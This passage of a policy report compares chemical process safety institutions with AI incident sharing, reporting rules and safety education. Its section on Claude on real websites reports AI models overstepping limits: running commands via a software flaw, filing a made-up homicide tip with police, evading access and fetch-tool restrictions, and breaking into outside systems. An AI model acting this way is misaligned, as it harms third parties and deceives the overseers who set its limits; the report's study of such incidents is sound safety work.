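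Even so, companies do not have to report everything. Vaughan and Kelly list an exemption for incidents that might involve litigation or "might be otherwise sensitive". Fatal accidents usually involve litigation, so the exemption probably removes many of the worst ones. Those are also the most likely to be publicly investigated, so the loss is less serious than it sounds. A near miss that a company considers embarrassing is more likely to never become known outside the company.

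The database is also small. It held more than 830 incidents from over two decades, or about 40 a year, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now*, and CCPS now reports more than 875. Vaughan and Kelly name 24 companies that took part early on. If each had submitted one incident a year, those 24 alone would have supplied 600 over 25 years. Exxon's internal system, whose software CCPS adapted, held nearly 10,000 incidents when Vaughan and Kelly wrote, though it also covered ordinary injuries that kept employees off work.

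Free riding may be part of the explanation, since a company that reads other companies' reports without submitting its own gets nearly all the benefit. In the original design, a company could read the database only if it contributed between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales. CCPS now says that participants "should" submit at least one.

Because companies choose what to send, the database is better for learning how accidents happen than how often they happen. Sepeda found that about a third of the incidents involved fires, and that problems with the condition of equipment contributed to almost 20%. Those figures could reflect either what goes wrong in plants or what engineers find worth writing up. They also come without a count of the plants or operating hours behind them, so nobody could use them to check a failure rate in a layer of protection analysis.

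### Measuring an incident by weight

Comparing companies' safety records requires a definition that leaves managers little room to decide what counts. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 provides such a definition. It classes a release as a Tier 1 event, the most serious kind, if more than a set weight of material escapes within an hour. The threshold is 5 kg for the gases most toxic to inhale, 500 kg for a flammable gas such as propane, and 1,000 kg for many flammable liquids. Methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal, is in the most toxic group, so that release was thousands of times the threshold.

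A release of any weight counts as Tier 1 if it has certain consequences, including a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, or an official evacuation. Other, smaller releases fall into Tier 2, where most thresholds are a tenth of those in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers near misses, for example when pressure rises past a safe limit and triggers an automatic shutdown. Tier 4 covers weaknesses such as overdue inspections.

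Trade associations have spread this kind of counting beyond oil refineries. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Process Safety*, the council's members report under the same practice and give each Tier 1 event a severity score from 0 to 135. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, invited all its members to adopt a common reporting method by 2020.

A weight threshold for reporting releases is somewhat arbitrary, since losing 4.9 kg of a very toxic gas can be nearly as dangerous as losing 5.1 kg. Companies also have to estimate how much escaped, and a plant manager may prefer a low estimate. But the manager cannot leave out a 50 kg release because it blew harmlessly over an empty field. Tracking releases by weight can also show that a plant is becoming less safe before anybody is hurt.

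### The FMF's agreement

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about the severe risks it works on. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
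- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or to act with a high degree of autonomy.

Suppose researchers at one company discover wording that gets their model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They can pass the wording to the other five companies, which can test it on their own models and adjust their filters. The FMF had already tried something similar with work that was going to be made public, arranging for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

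This information is more urgent than an entry in the chemical database, because a jailbreak matters most in the days before developers fix it, while the lesson about the valve will still be useful in 20 years. It is also more dangerous to publish, because an attacker could use an unfixed jailbreak as soon as it was published. Chemical companies keep their reports secret mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment. The FMF therefore has a better reason for secrecy than CCPS does, at least until the jailbreak is fixed.

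The FMF would find it much harder to keep contributors anonymous. The chemical database had 24 companies early on, many of them with similar equipment. The FMF has six members whose models differ in recognisable ways, so the other members could often guess whose model had failed. Its announcements do not mention removing the contributor's name. It instead limits what recipients can do with the information. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, which should stop a company from using a rival's report to improve its products in other ways.

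The FMF also says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not appear to have published the agreement. CCPS has posted its blank agreement online, so outsiders can read about the antitrust monitor and the confidentiality rules, though they cannot see the incidents.

In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The FMF has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

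Outsiders can verify very little of this. They know which companies signed, what the categories are and what recipients may do with reports, but not how many reports there have been, whether all six companies contributed, or whether anyone fixed a flaw because of a competitor's warning. The FMF could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of companies that sent them and the typical time to a fix, none of which would help an attacker. CCPS publishes a total for its database, so outsiders can tell that it has grown slowly.

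### Keeping sharing apart from reporting

The May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange from which everyone involved hopes to learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, generally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

The FMF wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the FMF "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". CCPS keeps regulators out of its database, presumably for much the same reason. The reasoning is sound, but the separation also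 suits members because it lets them discuss their failures without officials present. Whether the public benefits depends on how much members share, which outsiders cannot see.

The brief also warns against deadlines so short that companies have to report before they understand the cause. An authority can avoid this by asking for a short notification at once and an explanation later. The EU's code of practice works roughly this way, with an initial report followed by updates and a final report.

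Sharing can be more open than it is at CCPS and the FMF. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The aviation regulator funds the system and generally doesn't use the reports to punish unintentional violations. A similar body for AI could collect reports of failures from developers, withhold the details that would help attackers, and publish the rest.

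### Sharing information about copied models

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that members had used the FMF to exchange information about the copying of their models. A company can copy much of what a model does by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation.

Distillation is arguably a safety threat because the distilled model may acquire the original's knowledge of chemistry or hacking without its safeguards, and the original developer cannot monitor who uses it. But distillation also lets competitors offer a similar product at a lower price, so FMF members would want to stop it even if it were safe.

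The agreement's wording covers some kinds of copying better than others. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to get round a block is plausibly gaining unauthorised access, but this is less obviously true of a paying customer who breaks a contract by training a model on the answers. Antitrust law also becomes more relevant, because rivals who share information about suspected copiers might refuse the same customers. The FMF may have good rules for this, but outsiders can't check them without the text of the agreement.

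The Bloomberg report is still some evidence that the channel works. All the members lose when someone copies their models, and a company that reports copying presents itself as the victim. It has much less reason to report that its engineers set up a test badly and its own model did something wrong as a result. Chemical companies have supplied at least 875 accounts of events at their own plants, but there is no public evidence that FMF members have exchanged accounts of their own mistakes.

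### Legal duties in California and the EU

Lawmakers have made some reports compulsory. California requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Where | What a developer must report | First report due |
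|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury because someone stole, altered or gained access to model weights, or because the developer lost control of a model | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a weapon or cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | 15 days |
| California | A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days |
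| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

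Nearly all these duties cover actual harm but not the warning signs that precede it. California's rule on deception is the main exception, because it can apply before anyone gets hurt. The EU code also directs developers to reconsider their assessment of a model after a near miss that undermines it, but does not require them to notify the AI Office of each near miss separately.

Most of the public will not see the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymous, combined information once a year from January 2027. This will help reveal trends if there are enough reports, but there may be very few with only a handful of large developers and such high thresholds.

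### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models during tests and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

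On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police told reporters they heard about it the following week. They found the tip marked as spam, so no detective had spent time on it.

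A Beacon-style page for engineers who test AI agents might look like this:

| Part of the page | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Title | The website was real |
| What happened | An AI model was practising tasks on random web pages. It came to a police tip form, made up a sighting and pressed "submit". The message went to spam. The developer found it 72 days later. |
| Did you know? | The model's instructions banned logins, purchases and "destructive" submissions, but they did not ban filling in forms. |
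| What can you do? | Practise on copies of websites. If a test needs the live web, use software to block submissions instead of relying on instructions. Check the logs the same day. Tell the website's owner as soon as you find a problem. |

The only barrier that worked was a spam filter, and it worked by luck. Nobody had installed it to protect detectives from AI models, and it might have let the next message through, so a process engineer would give it no credit in a layer of protection analysis.

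The page would be useful to other developers because they run similar tests. According to Fortune's story, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its own models in September. The page would also be useful to developers that share suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases, all in tests built by the same outside company, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Any other developer using that company's tests would have wanted to know about the mistake at once.

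Anthropic disclosed more than the law required. The false tip almost certainly fell below the reporting thresholds in California and the EU, because no one died or was injured and it disrupted nothing. Evading the limits on the fetch tool comes closer to California's rule on deception, but Anthropic would have had to report it only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The four earlier break-ins are harder to classify under the EU code, because they were cybersecurity breaches that the model itself committed.

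Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic investigated itself and wrote the report. The October report does not state how many incidents Anthropic found, how many records it searched or how often the behaviour occurred. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests while it checked new monitoring tools.

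The police statement independently confirms the false tip. Outsiders know much more about another case because a government body ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats the institute's finding that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Another laboratory could try to reproduce that rate, but it doesn't show how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers, who use models with those safeguards on.

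### What is an AI near miss?

The FMF's May 2026 brief acknowledges that near misses can matter for safety and recommends sharing them voluntarily, but it does not define a near miss. The FMF's own agreement may not cover the police tip. Its three categories were evidently designed with attackers and dangerous abilities in mind, but no one attacked Claude Haiku 4.5, and it needed no special ability to fill in a form. On a generous reading, the first category could cover the behaviour as a flaw that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but the agreement's narrow focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks suggests otherwise.

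The EU code uses "near miss" in its ordinary sense, to mean a serious incident that could have happened but did not. That is a reasonable starting point, but two companies could apply it to the same logs and get very different totals. Chemical companies had the same problem until they agreed to count releases above set weights and particular events, such as the activation of a safety system.

Tier 3 could be adapted for AI. A developer would record a near miss whenever one safeguard failed and only a later safeguard, or luck, prevented serious harm. Examples would include a model agreeing to explain how to make a nerve agent and a filter blocking the answer, or a model gaining control of a stranger's server but doing no damage.

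A serious objection to sharing near misses is that there could be too many reports. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, records of what its models had done, for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's closer review of those found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. If developers reported every automatic flag, the important cases would be very hard to find. The FMF's brief makes a similar point about definitions that are too broad.

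A list of specific actions would narrow down what developers report. They could agree to report every case in which a model runs commands on an outsider's computer without permission, gets past a payment or access control, or sends false information to a public authority. They would also need to publish how many runs they had searched, since a company that tests its models more will find more problems. New kinds of failure would keep appearing, so the list would need revising far more often than a table of threshold weights for chemicals.

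Such a list would also take the decision about what counts away from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic judged that its cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip would count under a rule based on the action, regardless of who was right.

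## Education and professional qualifications

Engineers can only prevent or report a hazard if they recognise it, so CCPS tries to reach them while they are students. After a fatal explosion in 2007, government investigators helped by asking for chemical hazards to become part of the chemical engineering degree, and the body that accredits degrees agreed. AI safety has no comparable route into universities, partly because the people who build and test frontier models have degrees in many different subjects.

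### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive. On 19 December 2007, during its 175th batch, the reactor's cooling failed. The reaction produced heat faster than the reactor could lose it, and the rising temperature set off a second reaction that the owners probably did not know about. The reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, of whom 28 were working at nearby businesses.

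T2 had earlier warnings. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly. T2 kept changing the recipe instead of finding out why. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and investigators found no record of a new safety analysis. A consultant had told T2 that it needed a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through what could go wrong at each step of a process, but there is no evidence that T2 did one.

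The owners were a chemist and a chemical engineer. Both had degrees and industry experience, but neither had worked with reactive processes before. The engineer also served on the board that advised his old university on its chemical engineering curriculum.

Neither OSHA's process safety standard nor EPA's accident prevention rule applied to T2's process, because of the chemicals it used. By the time of the investigation, CCPS had a book of voluntary guidance on reactive hazards that anyone could read free online, but someone who does not know that a reaction can run away has little reason to look for it. A degree course could have taught T2's engineer about this danger.

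### How ABET changed the degree

ABET accredits engineering degrees in the United States. Accreditation is voluntary, and ABET relies on the professional society in each field to recommend what a degree should contain. For chemical engineering that society is AIChE, which hosts CCPS. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore needed to persuade only ABET and AIChE, and it asked both to add reactive hazards to the requirements.

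AIChE proposed going further and covering all process hazards. ABET approved the change in October 2011, nearly four years after the explosion (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness*, 2012). ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* still require degrees to teach students how to use science when they design and run processes, and to cover "the hazards associated with these processes". A revision in ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria* (2025) would keep that wording.

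The clause does not specify a number of hours, a list of hazards or an exam, so a university can satisfy it with a full course or with a few lectures spread over several courses. That flexibility probably made the clause easier for ABET to approve, but it also makes accreditation alone weak evidence of how much a graduate has learned.

### What CCPS offers students and engineers

CCPS was producing teaching material long before T2 exploded. In 1990 it published a book of safety homework problems for use throughout the degree and gave it to students for free. Its Safety and Chemical Engineering Education programme (SAChE) started in 1992 with 37 universities and later grew to more than 100. SAChE now provides short courses on subjects such as runaway reactions and layer of protection analysis. Students and early-career engineers who complete a set of 24 courses earn a certificate.

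Member companies pay for some of the teaching. In 2025, AdvanSix, BASF and LyondellBasell each sponsored a weekend boot camp at a university, where students learned how companies manage dangerous materials. CCPS also runs workshops for university teachers. In 2025 it worked with San Jacinto College in Texas and LyondellBasell to try one for teachers at two-year colleges. These colleges train the technicians who maintain and operate plants and face dangers like the one that killed two contract workers at LyondellBasell's La Porte plant in 2021.

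CCPS offers a professional certification for experienced engineers. Candidates need a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and five years' experience, or ten years' experience in process safety without such a degree. They must pass an exam and then renew the certification every year, which includes continuing education. Nearly 600 people hold it, about two for each of CCPS's 300 member companies, so people without it must do most process safety work. The certification is not a licence, so CCPS cannot stop anyone who lacks it from designing a plant.

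### Do graduates know more?

Universities teach more process safety than they used to. For *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025) surveyed chemical engineering departments at 95 institutions in the United States and Canada and compared the results with earlier surveys. The last column below is calculated from the percentages.

| Survey | Departments or programmes that replied | Share requiring a process safety course | Approximate number |
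|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The percentages exaggerate the change in the middle of the period. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of responding departments with a required course rose by ten points because fewer departments replied, while the number with such a course hardly changed. Departments that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported only 11% for 2006, apparently because it counted all 180 departments that received the questionnaire, including those that never answered.

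It is also hard to know how much of the increase came from ABET's new clause. The share was rising before the clause could have had much effect, and the clause never required a separate course. In 2023, another 46% of departments taught process safety only within other courses, and they expected less of their students than departments with a dedicated course did.

Ford and colleagues found that 37% of departments required none of CCPS's SAChE courses, and only 9% required 16 or more of the 36 then available. Departments of every type expected students to know least about codes and standards, which is discouraging for organisations that try to prevent accidents by writing guidance.

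None of this measures what graduates know. Teachers in the survey reported what they taught and what they expected students to learn, and no known study has tested graduates from before and after the change or compared their accident records. In a 2021 poll of readers of AIChE's magazine, 77% felt they had not received enough process safety education at university. But the poll did not separate recent graduates from people who had graduated decades earlier, so it cannot show whether the newer courses are better.

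Finding people to teach the subject remains difficult. Many university teachers have never worked in a plant, and one complained of the "reluctance of industry to share meaningful examples". Another said that most students find the subject boring. Daniel Crowl, a co-author of the study and of the most widely used textbook, thinks complaints about staffing these courses have not changed since 1990.

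### Why the chemical route worked

Chemical engineering had three advantages. Most of the people who design chemical processes take roughly the same degree, so a change to that degree reaches much of the profession. One accreditor sets the degree's criteria, on the advice of the society that hosts CCPS. Employers wanted the training enough to pay for some of it, presumably because they would otherwise have to teach new engineers themselves or risk an accident.

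AI has well-funded employers but only the beginnings of its own education and professional qualifications. By February 2026 more than 30 institutions offered a bachelor's degree in AI, according to a department head quoted in The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026). These degrees vary in content, and the University of Maryland's *UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI* (2026) announced two separate ones. Many people who work on frontier models have degrees in computer science, mathematics or physics instead, and those who test models for biological risks may be biologists.

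ABET is writing its first criteria for AI degrees. In October 2024 it chose CSAB, which already advised it on computer science and cybersecurity, as the lead society. An ABET commission approved the criteria in July 2026. A final vote was due on 6 November, but no result was known by early December. If the criteria passed, they will take effect in autumn 2027, three years after CSAB's appointment.

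CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) lists seven fundamental topics that an AI degree must cover, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". This phrase is so broad that a university could probably satisfy it with lectures on privacy and biased hiring software, without mentioning how to test whether a model can help make a weapon. The chemical engineering clause is also short, but it ties hazards to the processes that students learn to design. The AI criteria treat safety as a separate topic, so a department could assign it to a single lecturer and leave the machine learning courses unchanged.

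CSAB has also proposed that every computing degree should teach "the responsible use of artificial intelligence". This would reach far more students, but it covers using AI for computing work, such as writing software, rather than designing safe models. The proposal must go through a year of public comment before anyone can adopt it.

### Fellowships and auditors

Fellowships provide some of the AI safety training that universities do not. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers for a few months. Such programmes can change their content with each intake, which a degree cannot, but they select a small number of people who already want to work on safety. SAChE, by contrast, is meant for every chemical engineering student, including those who are not interested in safety.

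The Frontier Model Forum's list of its work up to July 2026 contains briefs, technical reports and comments to government, but no course, curriculum or qualification.

ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025, but it covers how organisations in general control their AI systems. SAFA's planners want to qualify auditors, but no known qualification shows that its holder can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or judge whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough.

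An exam for such auditors would need agreed answers. CCPS can examine engineers on its own management system, which has twenty elements and a book explaining them. An AI safety examiner could test candidates on statistics or computer security, but would struggle to mark a question on how much protection a model with dangerous biological knowledge needs, because the FMF's own members have not agreed on an answer.

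### The AI Safety Fund

The AI companies have put their shared money into research instead, through the AI Safety Fund, which the FMF manages. The fund's backers are the FMF's four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

The fund's first round gave 12 recipients an average of about $330,000 each to develop tests for biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's notice for that round, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, limited the money to research on models already deployed. A second round in November 2025 gave 11 recipients an average of about $470,000 each for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports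 that the fund chose these recipients from over 100 proposals.

The two rounds used more than $9.2 million, so at most about $2.8 million of the fund's $12 million remains. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research on urgent problems.

One of the fund's aims is to expand the AI safety research community, and its grants train the students and junior researchers who work on the funded projects. But the grants reach few people. The two rounds had 23 recipients, whereas American universities awarded at least 8,697 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering in 2022. Research grants also attract people who are already interested in a problem. T2's owners would not have applied for money to study runaway reactions, because they did not know their process could produce one.

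Spending on research first is still reasonable because many of the methods for AI safety do not exist yet. Chemists already understood runaway reactions in 2007, and the difficulty was getting that knowledge to a small company in Florida. A university could eventually teach with the tests the fund has paid for, much as SAChE drew on industrial experience, but somebody would have to pay to turn them into a course.

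### Would a degree be the right place?

A student who starts an AI degree in autumn 2027, when ABET's criteria are due to take effect, will normally graduate in 2031. Students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2022 did so before ChatGPT came out and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) existed. By the summer they graduated, the FMF was publishing advice on security for AI agents, which their first-year lecturers could hardly have planned for.

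Some lessons would last that long because they do not depend on the latest model. T2 got unexplained results in its early batches, adjusted the recipe and carried on. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that behaves strangely during training. Students could also learn how to tell whether two safeguards are independent and how many tests it takes to support a claim about a failure rate.

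Current AI safety methods suit shorter courses that employers can update and require. CCPS's certification is a better model than the degree because it accepts people from any scientific or technical subject and requires them to keep learning. A biologist who designs tests for an AI developer could qualify in the same way as a programmer. The FMF's small size would also help. If its six members required their staff to take a common course, they would reach many of the people who build frontier models without waiting for an accreditor. The course would have to be compulsory, since more than a third of chemical engineering departments require none of the SAChE courses.

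Such a course might have helped the engineers who let a Claude model practise on live websites without blocking it from submitting forms. It would be less useful to people who understand a danger but lack the time or authority to deal with it. T2's owners did not know that their reactor could explode, but the FMF's members have publicly acknowledged that their models could cause severe harm.

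## What happens when guidance is ignored

BP knew that its refinery in Texas City, Texas, was dangerous. In 2004 the refinery manager gave about 100 supervisors a presentation on the 23 people who had died there in the previous 30 years. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. BP belonged to CCPS, whose books had already covered several of the weaknesses behind the explosion, but CCPS had no power to punish the company.

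Inspectors, courts and insurers can make it expensive for a chemical company to ignore good practice, though at Texas City most of the expense came after the deaths. AI developers face fewer of these pressures, so more depends on whether they keep their promises.

### The Texas City explosion

The explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit that makes gasoline components. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet and was wrongly calibrated. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling. A separate alarm had failed, and nobody could see through the sight glass because it had been dirty for years.

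Ten minutes later the liquid spilled over the top of the tower and forced open relief valves that led to an old drum with a chimney open to the air. The liquid shot out of the chimney, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum. Most of the dead and injured did not need to be near the unit during the restart.

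CCPS had published relevant advice years earlier:

| CCPS's advice | What happened at Texas City |
|---|---|
| Process safety must be "adequately resourced and properly financed" (1992) | BP sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, with much of the equipment in disrepair |
| Review staffing changes for their effect on safety (1995) | The training department shrank from 28 people to eight, without a formal safety review |
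| Accidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal running (1995) | Supervisors started the unit with instruments they knew to be faulty, and operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row |
| Written procedures are the least reliable kind of safeguard (1996) | The tower had no automatic shutdown, so safety depended on operators following the procedure |

Some of this advice was too general to persuade a manager who wanted to save money, since "adequately resourced" does not specify how much to spend. The Chemical Safety Board evidently thought CCPS should write more on organisational change, because after the accident it asked for new guidelines covering mergers, budget cuts and staffing during start-ups.

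BP's own rules were more specific, and BP broke those too. They required extra experienced help during a start-up, but nobody replaced the one supervisor who knew the unit well when he left for a family emergency. They also required a formal review that would have cleared non-essential people from the area, but nobody held one. A supervisor signed a form stating that all the control valves worked, although operators had told him that one did not. A company standard required refineries to replace open chimneys, usually with a flare, when they made major changes to them. In 2002 engineers suggested connecting the unit to a new flare line, but the refinery manager chose a smaller line that saved $150,000.

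BP therefore had plenty of written guidance, some of it stricter than CCPS's. Other companies were also slow to act on CCPS's advice. In a 2002 survey that the Board cites, only 44% of chemical companies' procedures for reviewing changes covered organisational changes, although CCPS and the chemical trade association had both recommended this in the 1990s. This is only one survey about one recommendation, but such figures are rare.

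### Inspectors and fines

OSHA had the power to punish BP but seldom used it before the explosion. In the previous 20 years, at least ten workers had died at the site, and OSHA had proposed penalties totalling $270,255 and collected $77,860, or less than $4,000 a year. In 1992 its inspectors cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, replied that it had checked the equipment against an industry guide. OSHA withdrew the citation and never went back to inspect the drum.

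After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA told the President that it would give more weight to the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. It intended to rely mainly on planned inspections of a plant's whole safety system, each of which could take weeks or months. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, federal inspectors carried out nine of these between 1995 and March 2005, none of them at a refinery, and state agencies carried out 48. The targeted industries had about 2,800 sites, so at that combined rate inspecting every site once would have taken roughly 500 years. Inspectors made another 106 unplanned visits under the same programme, but these usually followed an accident or complaint and covered less.

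British inspectors, by contrast, visited each of the country's nine refineries every year and spent 80 to 150 days on each inspection. OSHA began a special inspection programme for refineries in 2007, so the old American rate does not show how often refineries are inspected now.

After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. BP's losses from the accident exceeded $1.5 billion, about 70 times as much. If its managers had believed the explosion was coming, those losses would have given them a much stronger financial reason than the fine to prevent it. Even after the fine, BP failed to correct some hazards it had agreed to fix, and in 2010 it paid another $50.6 million as a result.

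Fines this large are unusual. In 2025 OSHA's maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, so the total reaches millions of dollars only if inspectors find many violations and count them separately.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board can find out what a company would prefer to keep quiet. At Texas City, its investigators reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. They traced the causes beyond the operators to budget decisions at BP's head office in London, and they criticised OSHA for failing to inspect. OSHA would probably have been gentler if it had investigated itself. When the Board asked how many qualified inspectors OSHA had, OSHA did not provide the information.

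AIHA (2025) reports that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from the case have been successfully closed. One led the American Petroleum Institute to set minimum safe distances for portable buildings, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. TribLive notes that companies tend to adopt the Board's advice although the Board cannot enforce it.

Some companies do not act on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's recommendations. In 2021, an explosion at a Yenkin-Majestic resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed a worker. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the company has not answered the Board's letters, including one sent after it pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the accident. Since the conviction did not prompt a reply, another letter probably won't either.

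The Trump administration has repeatedly proposed closing the Board, which has just over 40 employees. Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration* reports the White House's argument that the Board duplicates work EPA and OSHA can do. That argument fits poorly with Texas City, where OSHA's own performance also needed investigating. Congress kept the Board open in January 2026 with $14 million for the fiscal year to September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

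The chemical industry also wanted to keep the Chemical Safety Board. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that the American Chemistry Council, which opposed EPA's 2024 accident rule, lobbied to save it. The Board cannot fine the council's members, and it gives them detailed accounts of competitors' mistakes at public expense. They may value that more than a stronger regulator.

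On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. OPB (2026) pointed out that under the President's proposed budget, the US Chemical Safety Board might run out of money before it finished investigating. The Board was still working in the autumn, and *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes its September report on an explosion that did $95 million of damage at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* describes rival stopgap bills that would fund agencies only until 4 or 11 December. No full-year budget for the Board was known at the time.

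### Insurers, lawsuits and closures

Insurers have a reason to check a plant's relief valves because they would have to pay for an explosion. But BP largely stopped buying outside insurance against very large losses in the early 1990s because it was rich enough to bear them itself. The companies best able to survive a disaster may therefore have the fewest outsiders checking on them, and this could also be true of the largest AI developers.

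Lawsuits cost BP far more than OSHA's fines did. BP set aside at least $1.6 billion to compensate victims, and in 2007 it agreed to plead guilty to a federal crime and pay a $50 million fine. The size of such claims should make other companies more careful, but a refinery manager may expect to change jobs before an accident happens. Texas City had had nine managers since 1997.

Governments rarely close American plants for being dangerous. OSHA needs a court order to do so, even when the danger is immediate. Owners sometimes close a plant after an accident because rebuilding would cost too much, as happened at a large Philadelphia refinery in 2019. BP, however, repaired its Texas City refinery and sold it in 2013.

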